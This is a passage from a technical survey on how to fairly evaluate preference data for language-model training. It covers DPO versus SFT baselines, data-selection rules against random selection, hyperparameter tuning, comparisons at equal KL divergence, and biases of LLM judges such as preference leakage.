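Geng and colleagues built preference datasets from all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5B and 72B. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The policy's score rose with the quality gap between the paired models up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than the starting checkpoint. During that training, the policy became less likely to give either response in a pair, so it may have been unlearning good behaviour.

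They also ran SFT on each Qwen model's responses. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the starting checkpoint, and stronger models produced larger gains. But even SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than the better of the two DPO runs that used the 3B model's responses as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues caution in a footnote that the starting checkpoint had already been trained on answers from humans and GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to learn from more SFT.

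#### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a list of weights. The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. On average, each update moves the student's weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's. The better teacher's weights are closer to the true weights, so this direction points partly towards the true weights even if both teachers are poor.

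Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarity between the true weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.10. When the classifier has 2,000 weights, two randomly chosen teachers typically give an $N$ of less than 0.02 in size, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

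Two Qwen models of different sizes come from the same developer, so unlike randomly chosen teachers, they probably share many mistakes, some of which the student may share too. The proof shows that learning from weak pairs is possible, but we need experiments to find out when it works for language models.

#### Mixed results since 2025

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested the hypothesis on reasoning. One dataset paired correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with incorrect ones from the same model. The other paired a 7B model's solutions with a 3B model's. DPO improved the starting checkpoint by a similar amount with either dataset.

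*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that training on pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search, lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. The paper also checked size-based labels against known correct answers. When exactly one response in a pair was correct, the larger model had written it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Such pairs made up less than a quarter of the data. In most of the others, both responses were wrong, so nobody can tell from correct answers alone whether the labels were right.

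### When DPO reduces to SFT

The source of the rejected responses may explain much of the disagreement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compares SFT on a fixed set of high-quality responses with DPO that uses the same responses as the chosen ones and samples the rejected ones from the current policy during training. The two methods gave very similar results, as the paper's theory predicts.

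The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this can happen. For one pair, it is

$$-\beta w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The first term in the brackets makes the chosen response more likely, just as SFT does. The second makes the rejected response less likely. But if the rejected response $y_l$ is a random sample from the policy itself, the average of the second term is

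$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

At the first step, $w$ is one half for every pair, so the gradient terms from the rejected responses average to zero, leaving only the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. At later steps, $w$ depends on the rejected response, so these terms cancel only approximately.

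Sharma and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as both teacher and labeller comes close to this case. Each pair contained a GPT-4 response, which GPT-4 probably preferred most of the time, and a response from the SFT model that DPO started from. At the start of training, DPO would then do roughly what SFT on GPT-4's answers does. Their pairs stayed fixed as the policy changed, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly to the rest of training, but it accounts for their result better than the bandit does.

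In delta learning, the rejected responses come from a smaller model. Their term in the DPO gradient doesn't average to zero, because the smaller model and the policy assign those responses different probabilities. DPO can therefore push the policy away from the smaller model's mistakes, which SFT on the chosen responses can't do.

### Which conditions matter

The two lines of work also tested SFT under different conditions. Sharma and colleagues' best SFT baseline trained 7B models to imitate GPT-4, which was far better than they were. Geng and colleagues' first experiments used SFT on responses no better than the policy's own, so the policy had little to gain from imitating them. The results agree that SFT is a strong baseline when its training responses are much better than the policy's and a weak one otherwise.

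The results truly conflict only for policies that have already learned from a strong teacher. Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback then added almost nothing, while Geng and colleagues gained 6.2 points over the Tülu SFT checkpoint. One likely reason is that the rejected responses differed. Another is that Sharma and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which depends on a judge's preferences, while most of Geng and colleagues' eleven benchmarks have checkable answers. The pretrained models also differ, and the data swap showed how much the effect of preference training can depend on the model.

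One experiment could separate these causes. A researcher would train three policies from a checkpoint already trained on a strong teacher's answers. Two would use DPO with the teacher's responses as chosen, one with rejected responses from the checkpoint and the other with rejected responses from a much smaller model. The third would continue SFT on the chosen responses. If only the DPO policy trained with the smaller model's responses beat the SFT policy, the source of the rejected responses would be the likely cause.

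SFT on the preferred responses should be the default baseline for a new preference-data method, because the researcher already has the data. It should start from the same checkpoint as the new method and have its own learning-rate search, since the best rate for DPO may be poor for SFT. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which studies pairs built from only two models, tunes both the learning rate and β and chooses them on a separate set of benchmarks. A similar search for SFT would make it less likely that a win over SFT only reflects bad settings for the baseline.

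SFT on the labeller's answers is an essential baseline when the labeller is stronger than the teacher used to train the starting checkpoint. If this baseline outperforms the preference-trained model, the labels may still be better than other labels, but anyone with access to the labeller would do better to train on its answers.

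## Changing only the preference data

A fair comparison changes only the preference data. This is hard because many new methods change the responses and the labels together, and the same training settings can suit one dataset much better than another.

### Crossing responses and labels

Suppose a new method changes how responses are both generated and labelled. To separate the two changes, a researcher can generate response pairs from the same prompts with the old and new procedures, then have the old and new labellers each label both sets, which gives four datasets. The researcher then trains one policy on each dataset, starting from the same checkpoint each time. This table shows invented win rates over that checkpoint.

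| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses | 60% | 63% |
| New responses | 66% | 75% |

Most papers would compare only the policies at 60% and 75% and report a gain of 15 points. The other two policies show that the new labels add 3 points on the old responses, and the new responses add 6 points with the old labels. If the two changes worked independently, they would add 9 points together. The other 6 points come from their interaction, since the new labels add 9 points on the new responses but only 3 on the old ones. This could happen if the new responses are close in quality and only a careful labeller can tell them apart. Someone who wants to relabel an existing dataset should expect a gain of about 3 points, not the reported 15.

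The interaction is also the hardest part to measure. It combines four win rates, so its standard error is twice that of a single win rate if the errors are independent. With 500 test prompts, the interaction's standard error is about 4 points, so an interaction of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Testing all four policies on the same prompts helps, because some of the errors cancel.

Some methods leave one cell of the table empty. DeltaQwen's labelling rule depends on which model wrote each response, so it can't label pairs that came from a single model. The old labeller can still label the new pairs, as in the RLCD paper's relabelling test. Geng and colleagues' Tülu 3 results fill three of the four cells. One policy was trained on the original data, and two were trained on small models' responses, labelled either by GPT-4o or by model size. All three scored within half a point of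 one another, so changing the responses or the labels made little difference, even though the new responses came from much weaker models.

If the method also changes the prompts, testing every combination of the three ingredients requires eight policies. Running the new method on the old prompts first and testing the new prompts separately requires fewer.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

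In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate four parts of preference training by changing one at a time. Their starting checkpoint, Tülu 2 13B (a Llama 2 model after SFT), averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks.

| Part | What they compared | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | From 51.5 for the worst to 61.0 for the best |
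| Algorithm | PPO against DPO on five datasets | PPO 0.7 points higher on average |
| Reward model | 70B against 13B, both trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 against 62.2 |
| Prompts for PPO | Prompts closer to the test tasks | Little or no overall change |

The data had by far the largest effect, but the 14 datasets differed in prompts, responses, labels and size (from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs), so the 9.5-point range reflects all four differences. A comparison of two versions of UltraFeedback comes closer to testing labels alone. Ivison and colleagues selected the chosen and rejected responses by an overall score in one version and by the average of separate scores for several aspects of quality in the other. Using the average raised the result by 0.7 points, from 60.3 to 61.0, which is no more than the average effect of switching algorithms.

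In their results, the five datasets ranked in the same order with DPO as with PPO, so the choice of algorithm wouldn't have changed which dataset looked best. It would have changed the margins between datasets, because PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO when trained on UltraFeedback but only 0.1 points higher when trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The reward model results show why a component needs testing inside the full pipeline. On the benchmarks with long answers, using the 70B reward model to pick the best of 16 responses produced a gain of 10.3 points over the SFT model, compared with 5.8 for the 13B reward model. After PPO, the larger reward model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points on the full suite, although accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. These figures all come from one 13B model built on Llama 2, and the relative sizes of the effects may differ for current models.

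### Shuffled labels and random rewards

A chance control keeps the whole training procedure but removes the part that is supposed to help. The control for a selection rule is random selection from the same pool. For labels, the researcher can flip each one with probability one half, which makes the preferences random but keeps the prompts, responses and number of training steps the same.

Flipping some of the labels affects the DPO loss in the same way as the soft labels described earlier. If the original labels are perfectly consistent, the score gap between the two responses that minimizes the loss falls to 0.85 with 30% of the labels flipped, 0.20 with 45% and zero with 50%. With fully shuffled labels, the average loss is lowest when the policy stays where it started.

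Zhang, Zhou and Cai ran DPO with 30% and 45% of the labels flipped, which is close to this control. The policy's gain over the SFT model, measured with their golden reward model, fell from 1.22 without added noise to 0.66 with 30% flipped and 0.14 with 45% flipped. The gain almost disappeared when the labels carried little preference information, which is good evidence that it came from the preferences.

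A policy trained on shuffled labels may still drift from the starting checkpoint, because it can memorise the random labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that a DPO policy could memorise randomly flipped labels completely, while a reward model built on the same network stayed at chance. If the shuffled-label policy clearly beats the starting checkpoint, some other part of the procedure must be helping. It could be the extra SFT on chosen responses that some DPO pipelines use to build a reference model.

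In reinforcement learning, the matching control gives each response a random reward. This control matters especially for Qwen models because earlier reports found that random or incorrect rewards improved their maths scores. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it when they trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in atmospheric science (*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*). Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 19 to 24 points on four kinds of unseen problems. With random rewards, scores on nine problem sets changed by between −3.9 and +3.0 points.

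The rewards in that experiment came from checking answers rather than from preferences, but a preference-data paper could use the same control. The control would also give a rough measure of noise. In Ran and colleagues' setup, a 3-point gain would have been no better than the best result from random rewards.

### Testing selection rules against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested its active selection rule in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. The rule favours uncertain prompts and large reward gaps. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback.

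The preference labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) or from a GPT-5 model. The paper describes the evaluation judge as separate from the labeller in one place, but elsewhere it states that the GPT-5 models were used for both labelling and judging. The table shows selected win rates over the SFT model, with the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds.

| Data | Preference model | Policy | Random | Active |
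|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
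| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, preference model and policy. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9.

Some of the win rates are misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. The paper therefore also tracked accuracy on standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness data with Beaver, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points under random selection and none under active selection. The paper suggests that active selection may protect fragile models from collapse. But with UltraFeedback and DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection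 and gained 1.1 under random selection. The evidence for a protective effect is weak, because one collapsed run in three would be enough to produce averages like these.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues got a much better result for selection from an existing dataset. Their rule scores each pair in two ways and keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores. The first score is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on validation data, and the second is how strongly the model already favours the chosen response. The table shows length-controlled win rates over the SFT model on AlpacaEval after DPO on UltraFeedback.

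| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the new rule | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs the new rule dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Training on the dropped pairs is a useful test because it shows that the pool contained both good and bad pairs for these models. But the dropped set has only 36% of the pairs, so a random 36% would be a fairer control. The rule also needs a labelled validation set and a label on every pair before any can be selected, so it can save training time but doesn't reduce the labelling needed.

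### What a tie with random selection means

A tie with random selection counts against a selection rule only if the pool contained better pairs for it to select. The simplest evidence that it did is another rule that beats random selection on the same pool. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, two rules did more than twice as well as random selection, so better pairs were available, and the three older rules that did worse than random failed to select them.

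If no rule beats random selection, even one that uses the correct preferences, the pool probably offered no useful choice between pairs. This can happen when each prompt has only two responses, or when the responses are near-duplicates. A rule can also tie with random selection because the two subsets overlap. If the rule keeps 64% of the pool, a random subset of the same size will contain about 64% of the pairs the rule kept, which reduces any difference between the two.

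Han and colleagues give a more exact account for DPO. Under their assumptions, and with enough labels, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction in which the model's weights could change, $I$ describes how much each direction matters to the policy, and $\dagger$ marks a (generalised) inverse. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the entries on the diagonal.

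Suppose only two directions matter, they matter equally, and each pair gives information about only one of them. If random selection puts 90% of the labels in one direction, the trace is $1/0.9 + 1/0.1$, or about 11.1. An even split gives $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$, so random selection needs almost three times as many labels to reach the same trace. If random selection already divides the labels evenly, no rule can improve on it.

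Han and colleagues' experiments favoured selection. They trained Pythia-2.8B on half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen either by their method or arbitrarily, and GPT-4.1 judged the outputs against the dataset's chosen responses. The policy trained on the pairs their method chose had the higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures. In another experiment, the baseline used the first 175 comparisons in the pool. However, several independent random draws would have made a stronger control in both experiments.

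*Random Is Hard to Beat* proposes that a modern policy's own responses are so informative that selection adds little. This would explain the ties, but not the three UltraFeedback results with GPT-5 models, where active selection was 4.3 to 6.5 points worse. If all pairs had been equally useful, the two methods should have tied. Either the active rule picked worse pairs, or its pairs needed different training settings. The paper used the same settings for both methods, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only one active rule and no model larger than 7B.

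### Which budget to equalise

"The same amount of data" can mean the same number of pairs, labels, generated tokens or dollars. Suppose one method samples two responses to each prompt and labels that pair, while another samples 16 and labels only the most informative pair. The figures in this example are invented, except for the prices of $1.30 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, which are close to those quoted earlier.

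With 10,000 pairs, the random method reaches a win rate of 60% and the selective method 62%. Each doubling of the pairs adds 2 points. Generating a response costs $0.003, which comes to $0.006 per pair for the random method and $0.048 for the selective one. In the table, the selective method always has 10,000 pairs, and the random method has as many as the same budget buys.

| What both methods spend equally | Random pairs | Random method | Selective method |
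|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs or labels | 10,000 | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Generated tokens | 80,000 | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Money, with human labels | 10,300 | 60.1% | 62.0% |
| Money, with AI labels | 36,300 | 63.7% | 62.0% |

The selective method is better when labels cost more than 3.6 cents each, and the random method is better below that price. At 3.6 cents, the selective method costs exactly twice as much per pair, so the same budget buys twice as many pairs with the random method, which is enough to make the two equal. Han and colleagues assume that labels cost far more than responses, which is reasonable for human annotators but often wrong for AI labellers.

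Whether to match pairs, labels or money depends on the claim. If the claim is about value for money, the researcher should count all costs, including the selection rule's running time. If *Random Is Hard to Beat* had equalised running time instead of labels, random selection could have completed about 20 cycles for each cycle of active selection.

Ivison and colleagues' results show that a dataset's size can determine whether it appears to work. DPO raised the average from 56.8 to 57.8 with 500,000 pairs from StackExchange, but the average was 56.7 with 60,908 pairs from the same source. A team that compared all its datasets at the smaller size would conclude that StackExchange votes are useless, even though the full dataset might still be worth using.

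Equal numbers of pairs don't guarantee equal training. If a team trains each policy until its validation score stops rising, one policy may receive far more updates than another, so a paper should also report the number of updates.

### Fresh responses and fixed datasets

Some methods generate new responses from the current policy during training. If their baseline uses a fixed dataset, the comparison varies more than the method's labels or selection rule. The new responses resemble the policy's current outputs, a reward model or judge has to label them, and the policy usually trains on more responses in total.

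Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested which of these differences matters. They compared ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with iterative DPO from the same starting data. In each of iterative DPO's three rounds, the policy generates new responses, and DPO trains on the best and worst of them according to a reward model trained on the fixed pairs. The paper also tests the authors' own method, which generates no new responses but trains on a weighted average of each binary label and the reward model's probability. The table averages two win rates for Pythia 2.8B, judged by the golden reward model.

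| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, adding the reward model's probabilities recovered about half of iterative DPO's 9.4-point advantage without any fresh responses. Crediting the whole advantage to fresh responses would therefore probably overstate their effect. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe their method as comparable to iterative DPO, although it remained 4.7 points behind. The ranking also depends on label quality. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model was so poor that each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse.

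The number of rounds also affects the comparison. With clean labels, iterative DPO reached only 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second. Stopping there would have made the fixed dataset look better.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the choice of responses can change the learned policy even when nobody's preferences change. They analyse Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its best policy is

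$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $\mu_j$ is how often the dataset samples response $j$. IPO therefore rewards a response for its average win rate against whatever else is in the dataset.

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. If the dataset samples all three equally often, A's average win rate is 55% and B's is about 62%, counting a response against itself as 50%. IPO then favours B, even though most people prefer A to B. If the responses instead come from a better policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, A's average is 53% and B's is 52%, so IPO favours A. In this example, a comparison between fresh and fixed responses would show a real difference even with identical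 labellers.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the order of the responses can't reverse in this way. But Chen and colleagues show that sampling mostly good responses can still make an IPO policy concentrate on fewer of them. When each round's policy supplies the next round's responses, training can also oscillate or collapse onto a few responses, depending on the settings and the preferences. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

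The cleanest solution is to give both methods either fresh responses from their own policies, with the same number of rounds, or a fixed dataset. If only the new method can use fresh responses, the researcher can save every pair from its run and use them as a fixed dataset to train another policy from the starting checkpoint. If that policy does equally well, the pairs themselves are valuable, but if it does much worse, the benefit came from generating pairs to suit the policy at each stage.

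### Tuning each method separately

Using the same learning rate and β for both datasets can favour one of them. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with many combinations of the two settings. For the 4B model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO with good settings improved the model by only 176 points, and the worst settings left it below its SFT checkpoint.

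They then repeated nine of the combinations with UltraFeedback in place of the original dataset, Dolci, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. They used a "regret" score to measure how well Dolci's best settings worked on UltraFeedback. A score of 0 means the best of the nine combinations and 1 means the worst.

| Model size | Regret on UltraFeedback with Dolci's best settings |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
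| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best settings for Dolci were the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback. A team that tuned on Dolci and reused those settings for an UltraFeedback baseline would have trained the weakest of the nine possible baselines. Conversely, a researcher who reuses an older method's settings may underestimate a new method.

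Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per combination, so chance may have affected some of the rankings. Some of the best settings were also at the edge of the range they tested, so even better ones might lie just outside it. They used only two datasets, which is too few to tell how often such large reversals occur.

A fair search gives each method the same number of trials, extends the range if the best setting is at its edge, and selects the setting that does best on validation prompts by the measure of interest. Validation loss is a poor substitute for this measure. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, picking the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.50 to 0.62, and for the 0.6B model that setting was the worst one for chat.

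The search can take less compute than nine full training runs. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.63 for the 14B model. Running all nine settings to the 30% mark and finishing only the best two would take about as much compute as four full runs. Finishing three or four would be safer for larger models, where early rankings are less reliable.

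### Comparing at equal KL divergence

Even after tuning, differences in the labels can leave one policy further from the starting checkpoint than the other. When labels favour response A over B 90% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is 2.2, compared with 0.85 at 70%, so the more consistent labels move the policy much further at the same β. AI labels tend to be more consistent than human ones, so comparing the two at a single β can confound label quality with how far the policy moved.

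Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* why it matters how far a policy moves from its starting point. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved further away, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy, and many later papers use similar plots.

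To compare two datasets this way, a researcher trains several policies on each with different values of β, measures every policy's KL divergence on the same held-out prompts, and plots win rate against divergence. Suppose dataset A gives a win rate of 62% at a divergence of 10 and 66% at 20, while dataset B gives 64% at 20. A team that trained only one policy on each dataset might compare A at 10 with B at 20 and choose B, although A has the higher win rate at equal divergence.

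Han and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2-large on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, their method picked 175 prompts from a pool of 1,000. In another, for each of 175 prompts, it picked one pair from eight responses. In both tests, the policies trained on selected pairs earned more reward at a given divergence from the reference model, so the advantage didn't come simply from moving further away from it.

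Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is most informative when both use the same training algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal divergence doesn't imply equal optimisation across algorithms. The earlier formula gives the divergence for best-of-n.

Comparing two datasets at a single divergence can also hide a real advantage. If one dataset's win rate keeps rising up to a divergence of 40 while the other's peaks at 15, a comparison at 10 misses the main benefit of the first dataset. A paper should plot win rate against divergence for both datasets, including the point where each curve begins to fall.

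## Measuring the difference: judges, length and chance

An experiment can give a misleading result even if it changes only the preference data. A win rate summarizes one judge's verdicts on a limited set of prompts, usually for a single training run of each method. A different judge, longer answers or an unlucky training run can change the win rate by more than the preference data does.

### Judges related to the training data

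Suppose GPT-4o labels the pairs for one policy, people label the pairs for another, and GPT-4o then judges both policies' answers. The first policy may win without being better, because it was trained on labels from the same model that judges it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

They describe three ways the model that produces training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. Or the two models can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

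In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues ran SFT on each set of answers with two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, producing three "students" per base model. The teachers then judged pairs of students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

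Take the student trained on GPT-4o's answers. Let $a$ be its win rate against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and $b$ its win rate when Gemini judges. Its leakage score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

and the score for the pair is the average of the two students' scores. If the students are evenly matched across the two judges, $a + b$ is 100% and the score is simply $a - b$. A score of 23.6% would then mean that GPT-4o gives its own student 61.8% of the wins, while Gemini gives that student 38.2%. The table shows scores for Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as the data generators.

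| Relation between data generator and judge | Training | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | SFT | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | SFT | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | SFT | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO | 5.2% |

The last row matters most for preference data. In that experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of responses, and the policy seems to have picked up far fewer of their preferences than it did when trained on their answers. A score of 5.2% could still decide a comparison between two datasets that finish three points apart. The gap between SFT and DPO also matters when a paper compares the two, and it is another reason to think that GPT-4's judging favoured Sharma and colleagues' SFT baseline.

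The score compares two judges with each other and uses no human labels. A high score shows that each judge favors its own family's models more than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. A low score can hide a bias that both share. Students of GPT-4o and Llama had scores close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen), while the four pairs that included Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%. The scores near zero may only mean that GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar responses.

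Much of the leakage seems to come through style. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified the right student among three 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting instead cut it to 9.8%. Maths questions showed the least leakage. When the team mixed the synthetic answers with other data, the score rose with the synthetic share, and no share was clearly safe.

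Later studies mostly confirm that judges favour related models, although they test a judge's preference for its own or its family's answers rather than leakage through training data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures each judge's preference against human labels and six control judges, and still finds a positive bias for most related pairs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further work that finds family bias after adjusting for response quality.

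Not every judge favors models from its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the win rate each judge gave its own family's model with the average win rate the other judges gave that model. The judge's figure was 3.8 points above the average for Gemma, 2.6 points above for Llama and 2.8 points below for Qwen.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) challenges the usual measurements of self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also miss the mistake when it judges, so preferring its own wrong answer isn't necessarily self-preference. The paper therefore checks how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

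### Choosing a judge and checking it against people

A researcher can list every model that wrote responses, labelled pairs or supplied SFT answers for any of the policies, then choose a judge from a different developer. If both policies have the same relation to the judge, as when two selection rules use the same labeller, most of the bias should cancel. The problem is worst when the judge is related to only one policy, as can happen when a policy trained on AI labels is compared with one trained on human labels.

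The list will seldom be complete, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Using two or three judges from different developers and reporting each one's win rate is safer. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 models as judges of generated conversations, shows how much a judge's rank can depend on the model that generated them. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

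An unrelated judge can still have other biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence of position bias in several model families, so evaluators should show each pair to the judge in both orders, whichever judge they use. Two judges may also agree because they learned the same biases from shared training data, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

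Judges therefore still need to be checked against people. Banerjee and colleagues used a Qwen model to label their synthetic pairs and an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge the policies. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. With agreement near 75%, the margin of error for 50 comparisons is about 12 percentage points, so this check would detect serious errors in the judge but not a slight bias.

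Banerjee and colleagues also tried a newer Qwen judge on 2,048 comparisons for each of five models per task. It agreed with gpt-oss-20b about as often as people did. The Qwen judge is from the same model family as the labeller, so if it gave the policies trained on synthetic data a higher win rate than gpt-oss-20b did, that would suggest leakage.

A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its errors favour one policy. Suppose people prefer each of two policies in 50 of 100 comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 80 times. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, the judge also reports a 50% win rate. If 18 of them favour policy A and two favour policy B, it reports 66% for A. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy can hide that judge's particular habits. For each policy, researchers should count the disagreements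 that favour it and those that go against it.

The same human labels can correct the win rate. Suppose the judge prefers A in 58% of 800 comparisons, and people label a random 80 of them. They prefer A in 75% of the cases where the judge chose A and in 18% of those where it chose B. The corrected win rate is $0.58 \times 0.75 + 0.42 \times 0.18$, or about 51%, which removes nearly all of A's lead. With 80 labels, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, which 400 labels would reduce to about 4.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, using human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons.

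### Longer answers

Preference training often makes answers longer, and judges often prefer longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length alone. They trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three datasets, first with an ordinary reward model and then with a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

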